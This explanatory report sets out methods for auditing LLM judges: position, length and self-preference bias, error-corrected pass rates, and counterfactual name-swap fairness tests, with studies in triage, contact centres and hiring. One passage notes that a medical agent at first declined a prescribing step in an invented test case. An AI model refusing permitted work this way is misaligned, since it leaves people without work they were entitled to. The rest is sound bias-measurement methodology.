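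Another common rule is to declare a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Soumik tested this rule against human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, the rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

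Zarei and colleagues had the judge analyse each summary in writing on four criteria before comparing the summaries on each criterion, and allowed it to declare ties. Together, these two changes reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either change. But that baseline is weak. With the article last, GPT-4o mini's disagreement fell from 82% to 36%, but it had been only 46% when the judge simply picked an overall winner. With the article first, picking an overall winner gave GPT-4o mini less disagreement (28%) than the combined method (36%). For the other three judges, the combined method did better than picking an overall winner in both layouts.

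The combined method also found a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, while 51% to 67% were ties in both orders. The study had no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the tied summaries were equally good. Evaluators who use such a method should publish the share of consistent winners alongside the disagreement rate, because a judge that always returned a tie would have a disagreement rate of zero.

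Developers can also train a judge to ignore the order. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge partly on examples that differed only in features such as order, length and format. Its agreement with human verdicts on the PandaLM benchmark rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. A version trained without the stage aimed at these biases still reached 75.7%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

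### Are longer answers better?

Length bias is harder to establish than position bias because a longer answer may contain more useful information. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The team then had the models revise their summaries until almost all were within 10% of a target length, after which the longer one won only 57%. But the revisions also changed the content, so we can't attribute the whole drop to length bias.

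Soumik separated length from quality with two kinds of pairs:

- **Padded pairs** compare an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that adds no new facts. A judge that cares only about quality should not prefer the longer one.
- **Cut pairs** compare a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer really is better.

All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the cut pairs, but they differed on the padded pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of verdicts for the longer answer exceeded the share for the shorter one by 44 percentage points. The difference was 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a much smaller effect when judges compared the safety of answers. Rewording one model's answers to make them longer,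 without changing their meaning, changed its win rate by less than 2.5 points.

Human verdicts can show whether readers share a judge's preference. Soumik had two people compare 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The 57% is a rough estimate because it comes from only two people, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

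### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A strong model will often write the better answer, so it may be right to vote for itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by subtracting independent judges' scores from the score a model gives itself. That accounts for the quality of the answer but not the ability of the judge. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be bad at recognising the correct solution, and might vote for any plausible wrong answer.

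Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

1. They chose questions that the judge had answered incorrectly and another model had answered correctly.
2. The judge compared these two answers, and they recorded the probability that it voted for its own wrong answer.
3. They replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge compare again.
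4. They subtracted the second probability from the first. What remains is the extra support that the judge gives to its own mistakes.

For mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, they could check which answers were correct. For open-ended tasks such as translation, they relied on the verdicts of other language models, which may have biases of their own.

On MMLU questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%. The probability was about 42% for other models' wrong answers, which served as the control, so its self-preference was 23 percentage points. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probability for its own wrong answers was 35.5%, which differed from the control by only 0.3 points. Without the control, both models would have seemed to favour themselves.

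Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the control. This figure averages many judges and tasks, including cases where the judge supported its own mistakes less than those of others, so it doesn't mean that self-preference is small for every judge. The larger Qwen 2.5 models, for example, still clearly preferred their own answers on several tasks.

A judge might also find its own mistake more convincing because it follows the judge's usual reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tried limiting the control to models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less certain, because fewer answers qualified.

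Telling the judge who wrote an answer can bias its scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when the judges didn't know the source. Scores rose when the work was labelled as the judge's own and fell when it was labelled as someone else's, whether or not the label was true. Evaluators should therefore leave authorship out of the prompt, and auditors can check this in the stored prompts.

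### The same comparison for groups of people

When a judge grades people's answers one at a time, there is no order to swap, but an auditor can still compare the judge's mistakes, as in the self-preference study. The auditor checks whether the judge passes the same share of each group's answers that deserve to pass, and whether it wrongly passes the same share of each group's answers that deserve to fail.

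Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 answers, 600 of which deserve to pass. The judge passes 95% of the deserving answers in group A but only 85% in group B, and wrongly passes 10% of the undeserving answers in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving answers that pass | 95% of 600 = 570 | 85% of 600 = 510 |
| Undeserving answers that pass | 10% of 400 = 40 | 10% of 400 = 40 |
| Total passes | 610 | 550 |

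The two groups' answers are equally good, so the whole gap between group A's pass rate of 61% and the other group's 55% comes from the judge's mistakes. The gap between native and non-native speakers in the earlier example (62% and 56%) is the same size, so it too could come entirely from the judge's mistakes, or entirely from differences in the quality of the answers.

A good overall accuracy figure doesn't rule out favouritism. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied a grader that checked whether models made up facts under six prompts. Its overall F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable answers under one prompt and only 1 of 38 under another. The samples were too small to rule out chance, and other language models supplied the reference labels. Still, error rates can be compared across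 groups of people in the same way, so an auditor needs a separate rate for each group.

A judge can distort the gap between two groups' pass rates even if its error rates are the same for both. Suppose it passes 90% of deserving answers and 10% of undeserving ones in each group. If 80% of one group's answers and 40% of the other's deserve to pass, the judge will pass 74% and 42%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 32.

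The comparison also has to allow for differences in quality within each group. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) discusses an earlier study of essays by English learners with four first languages. The Chinese group had the lowest agreement between the model and human graders, but it also had more low-level essays, which may have been harder to score. Comparing essays with similar human scores would separate the effect of first language from that of proficiency.

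### Correcting the pass rates

With the error rates for each group, an auditor can work backwards from the pass rate to the share of answers that deserved to pass. Let θ be this share, s the share of deserving answers that the judge passes, and f the share of undeserving answers that it passes. The pass rate p is then:

p = sθ + f(1−θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p−f) / (s−f)

For group A, this is (0.61 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.60. For group B, it is (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.60. The correction recovers the 600 deserving answers in each group. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

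Correcting both groups with the same error rates can make the result worse. If the auditor used the average catch rate of 90% for both, the corrected shares would be 63.8% and 56.3%, a gap of 7.5 points instead of the original 6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two AI models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. With separate error rates, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

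The intervals can be so wide because auditors don't know the true error rates. They have to estimate them from a sample of answers that people have graded. Suppose people grade a separate random sample of 100 answers from each group and find that 60 deserve to pass and 40 don't. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected share:

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² f(1−f)/m₀ + θ² s(1−s)/m₁] / (s−f)²

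Here n is the number of answers the judge graded (1,000), m₀ the number of human-graded answers that deserve to fail (40), and m₁ the number that deserve to pass (60). The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 3.5 points for group A and 4.9 for group B. The table compares the resulting gap with the gaps from other methods, assuming the sample matches the true rates exactly.

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
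|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rates, uncorrected | 6 points | ±4.3 |
| The 200 human grades alone | 0 points | ±13.6 |
| Correction with estimated error rates | 0 points | ±11.9 |
| PPI++ | 0 points | ±8.8 |

The uncorrected gap has the smallest margin of error but is the only wrong estimate. The correction removes the false gap, but the auditor still can't exclude a true gap of 10 points in either direction. The corrected estimate is also only slightly more precise than one that ignores the judge and uses just the 200 human grades. With more than about 250 human grades per group, an estimate from those grades alone would be more precise than the corrected one.

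PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, makes better use of the sample. It starts with the share of human-graded answers that deserved to pass. It raises this estimate if the judge passes a larger share of the 1,000 answers than of the sample, and lowers it if the judge passes a smaller share. PPI++ needs a sample that represents the group, whereas the correction also works if the auditor deliberately includes extra failing answers, as long as the error rates stay the same. PPI++ isn't always accurate either. In Fiedler's biology example, it got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

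Very small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of one kind for a film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero, which is impossible. Using error rates from another group isn't a safe solution. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for pairs that did.

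### What if the human graders are biased?

These methods treat human grades as the truth, but human graders can be unfair too. Suppose the judge and the human graders wrongly fail the same 90 deserving answers in group B because of the dialect they are written in. Only 510 answers will then be counted as deserving to pass. The judge will appear to catch all of them, and the correction will give 51% for group B and 60% for group A. The judge will seem to have a better catch rate for the group it treats unfairly, and the corrected gap of 9 points will be wider than the original one.

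Human graders also disagree with each other. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that the average difference between two people marking the same computer science exam ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, depending on the pair of graders. But *LLM Judges as Raters* found that strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much among LLM judges as among trained people, so human grades are still a useful standard if evaluators collect them carefully.

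Having several people grade each answer reduces random mistakes, just as running an LLM judge several times does, but if all the graders are prejudiced against a dialect, it can't remove that prejudice. It helps to choose graders who know the dialect or the subject. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled material very differently from people who weren't.

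The graders shouldn't see the writer's name or group, though they may still recognise a dialect. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdict. The form for human labels in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the labels towards that verdict and made the judge seem more accurate.

The sample should also include good answers that lack an irrelevant feature the judge might reward, and bad answers that have it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most safe answers in a sample begin with an apology, a judge can agree with people just by rewarding apologies. Similarly, if nearly all the good essays in a sample are in standard English, the sample can't show whether the judge rewards good arguments or standard English.

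Evaluators should publish every grader's labels, not only the majority label, and the rate of disagreement in each group. An auditor can then repeat the correction with each grader's labels. If the gap between the groups disappears with one grader's labels but remains with another's, the result depends on whose standard the auditor accepts. A gap that remains with all of them is stronger evidence of a difference, but the graders may still share a bias.

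## Testing for unequal treatment of people when verdicts also vary by chance

An auditor can test whether a judge's verdict depends on who wrote an answer by changing the writer's name, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and having the judge grade the answer again. This is a *counterfactual test*, and the share of answers whose verdict changes is the *counterfactual flip rate*.

Unlike a comparison of pass rates, this test rules out differences in answer quality, but a verdict can still change by chance.

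### What chance adds to the flip rate

Suppose the judge passes an answer with probability p under one name and q under another. The verdict then changes with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). As in the order-swap test, subtracting the average rerun disagreement leaves the squared difference between the two probabilities, so:

flip rate = average rerun disagreement + (p−q)²

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) derives the flip rate for fairness tests of medical AI systems. If the name has no effect, the flip rate equals the rerun disagreement rate. If the name has an effect, the flip rate rises only by the square of that effect, so a small effect barely changes it.

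| Difference in pass probability | Increase in the flip rate | Passes lost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.04 points | 20 |
| 5 points | 0.25 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 1 point | 100 |
| 30 points | 9 points | 300 |

Suppose that each of 1,000 answers passes with probability 0.9 under name A and 0.8 under name B. The rerun disagreement rate is 18% under name A and 32% under name B, an average of 25%. The flip rate between the names is 26%. An auditor who compared the 26% with the 25% might conclude that the judge is fair, although about 100 fewer answers pass under name B. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error on the flip rate is almost three points, so the auditor couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the one-point difference.

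The auditor also has to rerun the judge under both names. Rerunning it only under name A gives a chance level of 18%, which makes the name's effect on the flip rate look much larger than it is. Rerunning it only under name B gives 32%, so verdicts would seem to change less often when the name changes than when it stays the same.

The formula also works for judges that use more than two verdicts, such as scores from 1 to 5. The last term is then half the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each score.

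### Counting the direction of the changes

The bias is much easier to see if the auditor counts which way the verdicts changed. In the example, the expected results for the 1,000 answers are:

| | Passes under name B | Fails under name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes under name A** | 720 | 180 |
| **Fails under name A** | 80 | 20 |

The flip rate adds the 180 and the 80 together, so it doesn't show that name A did better in most of the changed verdicts. A *signed paired test* compares the two numbers. The best known is McNemar's test, which ignores the 740 answers that got the same verdict twice. If the name had no effect, each of the 260 changes would be equally likely to favour either name. About 130 would favour name A, and rarely more than 16 above or below that. The chance of a split as uneven as 180 to 80 would be less than one in a billion.

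The test needs only one run per answer under each name. Chance makes individual verdicts unreliable, but it doesn't favour either name, so it tends to cancel out over many answers. The difference between 180 and 80 also gives an estimate of the bias, a pass rate 10 points lower under name B, with a margin of error of about three points.

With about 200 answers, or 400 verdicts, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Detecting the same difference for one student's answer would also take about 400 verdicts, 200 under each name. The auditor can therefore find that a judge disadvantages a group long before anyone can prove that it disadvantaged a particular person.

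Very small tests can't detect unequal treatment, because at least six verdicts must change, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% threshold. If only four change, all four would go against the same name by chance one time in eight.

An auditor who runs the judge several times on each essay under each name can calculate the difference in pass rates between names for each essay, then test whether those differences tend to favor one name. The auditor shouldn't count each run as an independent observation, because repeated runs use the same essay. With five runs per name on each of 20 essays, the sample size is still 20.

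### When opposite effects cancel

A signed test can miss a bias that helps a group on some answers and hurts it on others. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are about engineering and half about childcare. The engineering answers pass 90% of the time under a man's name and 70% under a woman's, and the childcare pass rates are reversed. Over all the answers, 170 verdicts change in favour of each name, so the test detects no bias.

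The flip rate is 34%, compared with an average rerun disagreement rate of 30%, which is a hint of unequal treatment. The auditor can investigate by running the signed test separately for each subject. In engineering, 135 changes favour the man and 35 favour the woman, and in childcare the numbers are reversed. The auditor should choose the subjects before looking at the results, because searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up an uneven split by chance.

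The flip rate is also more sensitive when the bias affects only a few answers. If 100 of the 1,000 answers always pass under name A and always fail under name B, and the name doesn't affect the others, the overall pass rate falls by 10 points, as in the first example, but the flip rate is 10 points above the chance level instead of one. Together, the two measures can show whether a bias affects many answers slightly or a few answers strongly.

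### Chance levels in medical AI agents

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured rerun disagreement with FairMedAgent, their software for testing AI agents that make medical decisions. The agents work through a patient's case in several steps, including assessing its urgency, ordering tests and prescribing painkillers. They don't grade anything, so we can't infer from the results how often a judge's verdict would change on a rerun, but the method is the same for judges.

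The main test used 16 invented cases and a hosted model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent handled each case ten times with the same patient description, and Bellibatlu and colleagues compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. Overall, 8.7% of the pairs disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs.

A flip rate of 10% would therefore be well above the chance level for the first decision and below it for the second. If a judge grades essays on several criteria, auditors need a chance level for each one. The instructions gave the agent no criteria for when to advise caution, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question. A vague rubric could also make a judge's verdicts less consistent.

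The agent gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and its answers varied in the other 21.

The chance level also varied widely across a panel of six models, from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 mini, although these two are similar in size. Each model ran at its default settings, which explains some of the difference. An auditor can't take the chance level from a study of another model, or of the same model in another configuration.

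In a small pilot, the agent handled four cases once under each of several patient descriptions, making 24 decisions per description. When the patient was described as a Black woman on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), 6 of the 24 decisions differed from those for the reference patient. But 5 of the 24 also differed when the agent saw the reference description a second time. Without this repeat, the six differences, which chance could explain, would have looked like evidence of bias.

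Even that control was flawed, because the prompts behind the prescribing decisions differed in more than the patient description. The agent had at first declined to complete the prescribing step for the reference patient, and the second request added wording about the cases being invented. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew no conclusions about bias from the pilot. They found the problem only because both wordings were available to compare.

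### Judges of contact-centre staff

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) examined a case closer to the grading of people's work. It tested 18 language models as judges of contact-centre employees' calls with customers. The judges read transcripts of 3,000 real calls and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had resolved the customer's problem. Such evaluations can affect pay and promotion.

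Mayilvaghanan and colleagues varied 13 features that they considered irrelevant, including the employee's gender, religion, job title and politeness. On average across these features, 5.4% to 13.0% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. They also had each judge evaluate the original transcripts several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

| Judge | Flip rate | Rerun disagreement |
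|---|---|---|
| claude-4-sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| claude-3-5-haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| deepseek-r1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

The flip rates of claude-3-5-haiku and deepseek-r1 are nearly the same, but most of deepseek-r1's flips could be due to chance. claude-3-5-haiku never changed its verdict on an unchanged transcript, so its flips probably came from the changes to the text.

That doesn't make deepseek-r1 the fairer judge. If its rerun disagreement is the same for the altered transcripts, 1.88 points of its flip rate remain after subtracting chance. The square root of 0.0188 is about 0.14, so a consistent 14-point shift in the probability of a "yes" could produce them. The results for claude-3-5-haiku don't prove discrimination either, because its changed verdicts may have favoured each group equally often. In that case, it would be sensitive to irrelevant details but wouldn't disadvantage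 any group overall.

The published measures can't settle this, because they count changed verdicts without recording the direction of the change. For example, changing the employee's gender altered 6.8% of the verdicts on average, but that figure doesn't show whether women or men did worse. The study also reran the judges only on the original transcripts, so we don't know how often verdicts on the altered ones change by chance. It doesn't report the number of reruns, so it's hard to know how far to trust claude-3-5-haiku's 0%.

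Another problem is that language models rewrote parts of the transcripts and sometimes changed more than they were supposed to. The original transcripts came from speech recognition and contained errors. In one example, an employee's words appear as "payments are completed are is soon unable able to cancel our refund". The version meant to sound more direct reads "The payments are finalized, and unfortunately, we cannot cancel or refund them." It is also much clearer, so a judge could reasonably rate the employee higher for it.

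Even a name change could alter more than one feature. In another example, replacing "monica" with "dmitri volkov" changes the employee's apparent gender and adds a surname. The version that signals a disability adds a short exchange in which the employee asks for extra time and the customer agrees.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to filter out rewrites that it classified as changing the meaning, including 16% to 20% of those that added ethnic or religious expressions. People then checked the remaining versions and rejected no more than about 2% of any type. But two texts can have the same meaning and still differ in clarity. Claude 4 Sonnet was also one of the judges and had the lowest flip rate, perhaps partly because it had helped filter the versions.

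An auditor could control for the tidying by having the same language model clean up the original without changing its style, then comparing the two cleaned-up versions. Outsiders can't do this with the real calls from the contact-centre study, because the company can't release its proprietary transcripts. The researchers promise to release 1,200 synthetic transcripts, which would let others repeat the method but not check the main results. Releasing only the verdicts for each pair would have been enough for others to count how many changed in each direction.

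### Women and men in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) counted which way verdicts changed when a patient's gender changed. Five language models assigned emergency patients a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), using cases from hospital records in Boston with invented first names. For 9,346 patients, the models saw one version as a woman and one as a man, at temperature zero. A model that gives the woman a less urgent level than the man could make her wait longer for the same condition.

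In another version of the test, Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and gender. Their example shows that this makes the two texts in a pair identical. Any difference between the two levels should then be due to chance, so this version also works as a rerun test, although the study doesn't present it as one.

| Model | Flip rate with name, age and gender | Changes against women for each change against men | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
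|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

DeepSeek is a real case of a biased model whose flip rate is close to the chance level. Its flip rate was almost the same whether or not it was given the patient's gender. But when it was given the gender, about 770 of the changes went against the woman and 360 against the man, while the changes were evenly split when it wasn't. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where 91 changes went against women and 10 against men.

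Young and Matthews concluded that all five models react to gender more than chance would explain. They measured chance variation only for Gemini, by sending it 500 cases twice, and 2 of the 499 valid pairs (0.4%) got different levels. The figures without names suggest that 0.4% is far too low for the other models, especially Nemotron and Mistral. Those figures are an imperfect substitute for reruns, because a case without the patient's age may be harder to assess and so produce more disagreement.

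The rerun control also used a different hosting service from the main test, which may itself change the results. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender words or only the name, Gemini's flip rate was about 19%, compared with 11.7% when they changed both. They suggest that a matching name makes the gender clearer and the model more stable. But they ran the partial changes on the second service and apparently compared the results with original levels from the first, so the switch may have caused some of the flips.

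Opposite effects may partly cancel in GPT-4.1 Nano's results. Its overall ratio of 1.11 is close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. But the ratio was 0.80 for patients under 45, meaning more changes went against men, and 1.68 for those 65 and over. The breakdown by age has no margins of error, so it would need confirmation on new cases.

Both studies also tested an instruction to ignore personal characteristics. In the contact-centre study, the flip rates of eight judges changed by −4.2 to +0.3 points. In the triage study, Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to gender, but the changes were almost evenly split between women and men, so the instruction may simply have made the model less consistent. The instruction barely changed the imbalance for DeepSeek. An auditor who tests such an instruction needs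 new reruns with the instruction included, because it can change the rate of chance flips as well as the bias.

### What a deterministic judge changes

With deterministic inference, the rerun disagreement rate is zero, so every changed verdict comes from the changed text. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always achieve this. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it removed all disagreement for three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but disagreement remained in 2.7% of comparisons for the fourth and 2.3% for a hosted model.

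A deterministic judge does not show how close a verdict was, so it can also exaggerate or hide the effect of a name. Suppose a judge with some randomness passes one answer 51% of the time under name A and 49% under name B. A deterministic version that always gives the more likely verdict would pass the answer under name A and fail it under name B, making a difference of two percentage points look like a complete reversal. If another answer passes 95% of the time under name A and 65% under name B, the deterministic judge would pass it under both names, and the test would miss a difference of 30 points.

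A majority vote has a similar but weaker effect. With five runs, pass probabilities of 60% and 40% become 68% and 32%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 37. Probabilities of 95% and 85% become 99.9% and 97.3%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 3.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing whichever version of the judge people will use. If a deterministic judge decides whether students pass, its verdicts, including the reversals in close cases, are the ones that affect them.

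Rerunning a deterministic judge does not show how often a small change to the text might tip a close verdict, so a better control is to swap two names from the same group. Young and Matthews replaced, for example, "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both of which they classed as Black women's names. With DeepSeek, such swaps changed 9.9% of the levels, nearly as many as changing both name and gender, but the changes were evenly split. Changing only the gender and keeping the name changed 11.0% of the levels, with 1.57 changes against women for each change against men. The patient's gender therefore had little effect on how many levels changed but a clear effect on the direction of the changes.

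### The runs an auditor should make

For the 1,000 pass-or-fail answers, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Look at what the judge sees.** Check the stored prompts for names and other signs of the writer's background. If the judge never sees a name, a name swap tests a situation that doesn't occur, and the auditor has to test the signs that do appear, such as dialect.
2. **Decide on the comparison in advance.** Choose the groups, several names for each, any subgroups to examine separately, and the smallest difference in pass rates that would matter.
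3. **Estimate the chance level.** Grade a varied sample of answers several times without changing anything, and use the result to decide how many answers the main test needs. Very small samples are unreliable. When Bellibatlu and colleagues increased theirs from 4 cases to 16, the estimate fell from 13.6% to 8.7%, and the number of cases needed to expect 25 changed decisions rose from 184 to 289.
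4. **Grade every answer at least twice under each name.** Use the same judge version, settings and hosting service throughout, and mix the runs in random order. Runs under the same name give the two rerun disagreement rates, and runs under different names give the flip rate.
5. **Add a control swap.** Replace some names with others from the same group to see how much any change of name affects the verdicts.
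6. **Test the direction.** Compare the pass rates under the two names for each answer, and test whether the differences lean one way. Publish the number of changes in each direction, the flip rate, both rerun disagreement rates, and the difference in pass rates with its margin of error. If the test finds no difference, the margin shows how large a bias it could have missed.
7. **Run the chosen subgroups separately.** If the flip rate is clearly above the chance level but the changes are evenly split, look for opposite effects that cancel.
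8. **Spend any remaining runs on the answers whose verdicts changed.** Grade them 20 or more times under each name, and at a higher temperature if the judge is deterministic. This shows which verdicts were close and which answers a person should grade again. To estimate how much the name affects those answers, use only the new runs, because choosing answers whose verdicts changed makes the effect in the original runs look larger than it is.

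## How the design of a fairness test shapes its result

Two auditors who both swap names carefully and allow for chance can still reach opposite conclusions about the same judge if one has it rate applications one at a time and the other has it rank them side by side.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found such a reversal when 14 language models assessed invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated each request from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below White claimants, equivalent to dropping one place in one of every 15 lists. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below White claimants, which could be chance, and Black claimants showed no clear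 difference.

### Repeating the test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three proprietary ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Most requests concerned job applicants, loan applicants or emergency patients. Each field had 12 profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 names that signal race and gender. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions (such as whether to shortlist an applicant), and ranked four profiles at a time, with ties allowed.

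Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people with White people, and women with men. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 36 tests would look significant by chance alone, so they applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold. None of the differences met it. For example, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White applicants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

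Black job applicants were still rated 0.047 points higher than White ones, and Black loan applicants 0.045 points higher. Either difference would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. In triage the difference was 0.003 points. Lukk's rating advantage may therefore also exist in hiring and lending, at about half the size.

Vohra and Ravikiran decided in advance that their main test would be for a reversal for Black job applicants. That was an odd choice, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Lukk's clearest reversal was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked every other group and found no reversal, but their margins of error were too wide to rule out one of the size Lukk reported.

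The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 positions. On a common scale, this effect was about twice the largest difference between groups, though the comparison is too uncertain to show that order matters more. The direction of the order effect can also vary. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models compared pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

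### How small a bias could the study have missed?

A study that finds no difference may be too imprecise to detect one. An *equivalence test* addresses this by checking whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran took their limits from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The test succeeds if the whole 90% interval around the estimate lies between the negative and positive limits.

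For hiring, the first 150 lists per model gave too wide an interval, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more. They disclose that they did this after seeing the first result. In the combined data, Black and White applicants differed by 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027:

0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to +0.052

Both ends are within 0.067, so a ranking penalty of that size is unlikely. This conclusion applies only to Black applicants, because the published calculation doesn't cover Asian applicants, the group for whom Lukk had found the penalty.

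The smallest ranking differences the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. A penalty of 0.067 positions could go undetected in either field, so the ranking result is conclusive only for hiring.

A result can pass an equivalence test even when there is an effect. The interval for the hiring ratings runs from about 0.01 to 0.084 points, so it is within the limit of 0.090 but doesn't include zero. With Lukk's results as limits, the test can show whether the effect is as large as in the earlier study, but not whether it is small enough to be harmless. For the 1,000 pass-or-fail answers, an auditor should choose the limit by deciding how large a difference in pass rates would matter to the writers.

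Vohra and Ravikiran also added *planted disparities*, differences of known size, to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis could find them.

| Planted difference | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but only the two larger ones are clearly different from zero. The analysis would have detected a large bias in triage, but could have missed one as small as those Lukk reported. The study also didn't measure whether the models noticed what the names were supposed to signal, and planting a difference in the rankings can't show this.

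As a third check, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Black claimants again scored higher in the ratings (by 0.193 points) and Asian claimants again placed lower in the rankings (by 0.064 positions), but both results could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the aid requests may produce the reversal.

### A gap between applications, not groups

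The largest apparent bias in the study came from a mistake in its design. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. Under one new wording, Black applicants seemed to score 0.42 points lower than White applicants, or 0.32 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores vary).

But the two groups had different applications. The software had assigned names in a repeating pattern that happened to line up with the numbering of the applications, so each application appeared only with certain names. Similarly, if you deal a pack of alternating red and black cards to two players, one player gets all the red cards.

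In the main test, where every application appeared under every name, the applications that now had Black names had averaged 2.96 points and those that now had White names 3.39. This gap of 0.43 points existed before anyone changed the instructions, and it hardly changed under the new wording, when the averages were 3.01 and 3.43. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. When they repeated the test with an equal number of names from each group on every application, it was +0.01.

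An auditor can catch this mistake by comparing the original scores of the answers assigned to each group before looking at the effect of the names. If the averages differ, the groups didn't get the same answers. This check matters most when the auditor tests only a sample, because a design balanced over all 1,000 answers may not be balanced over 100 of them.

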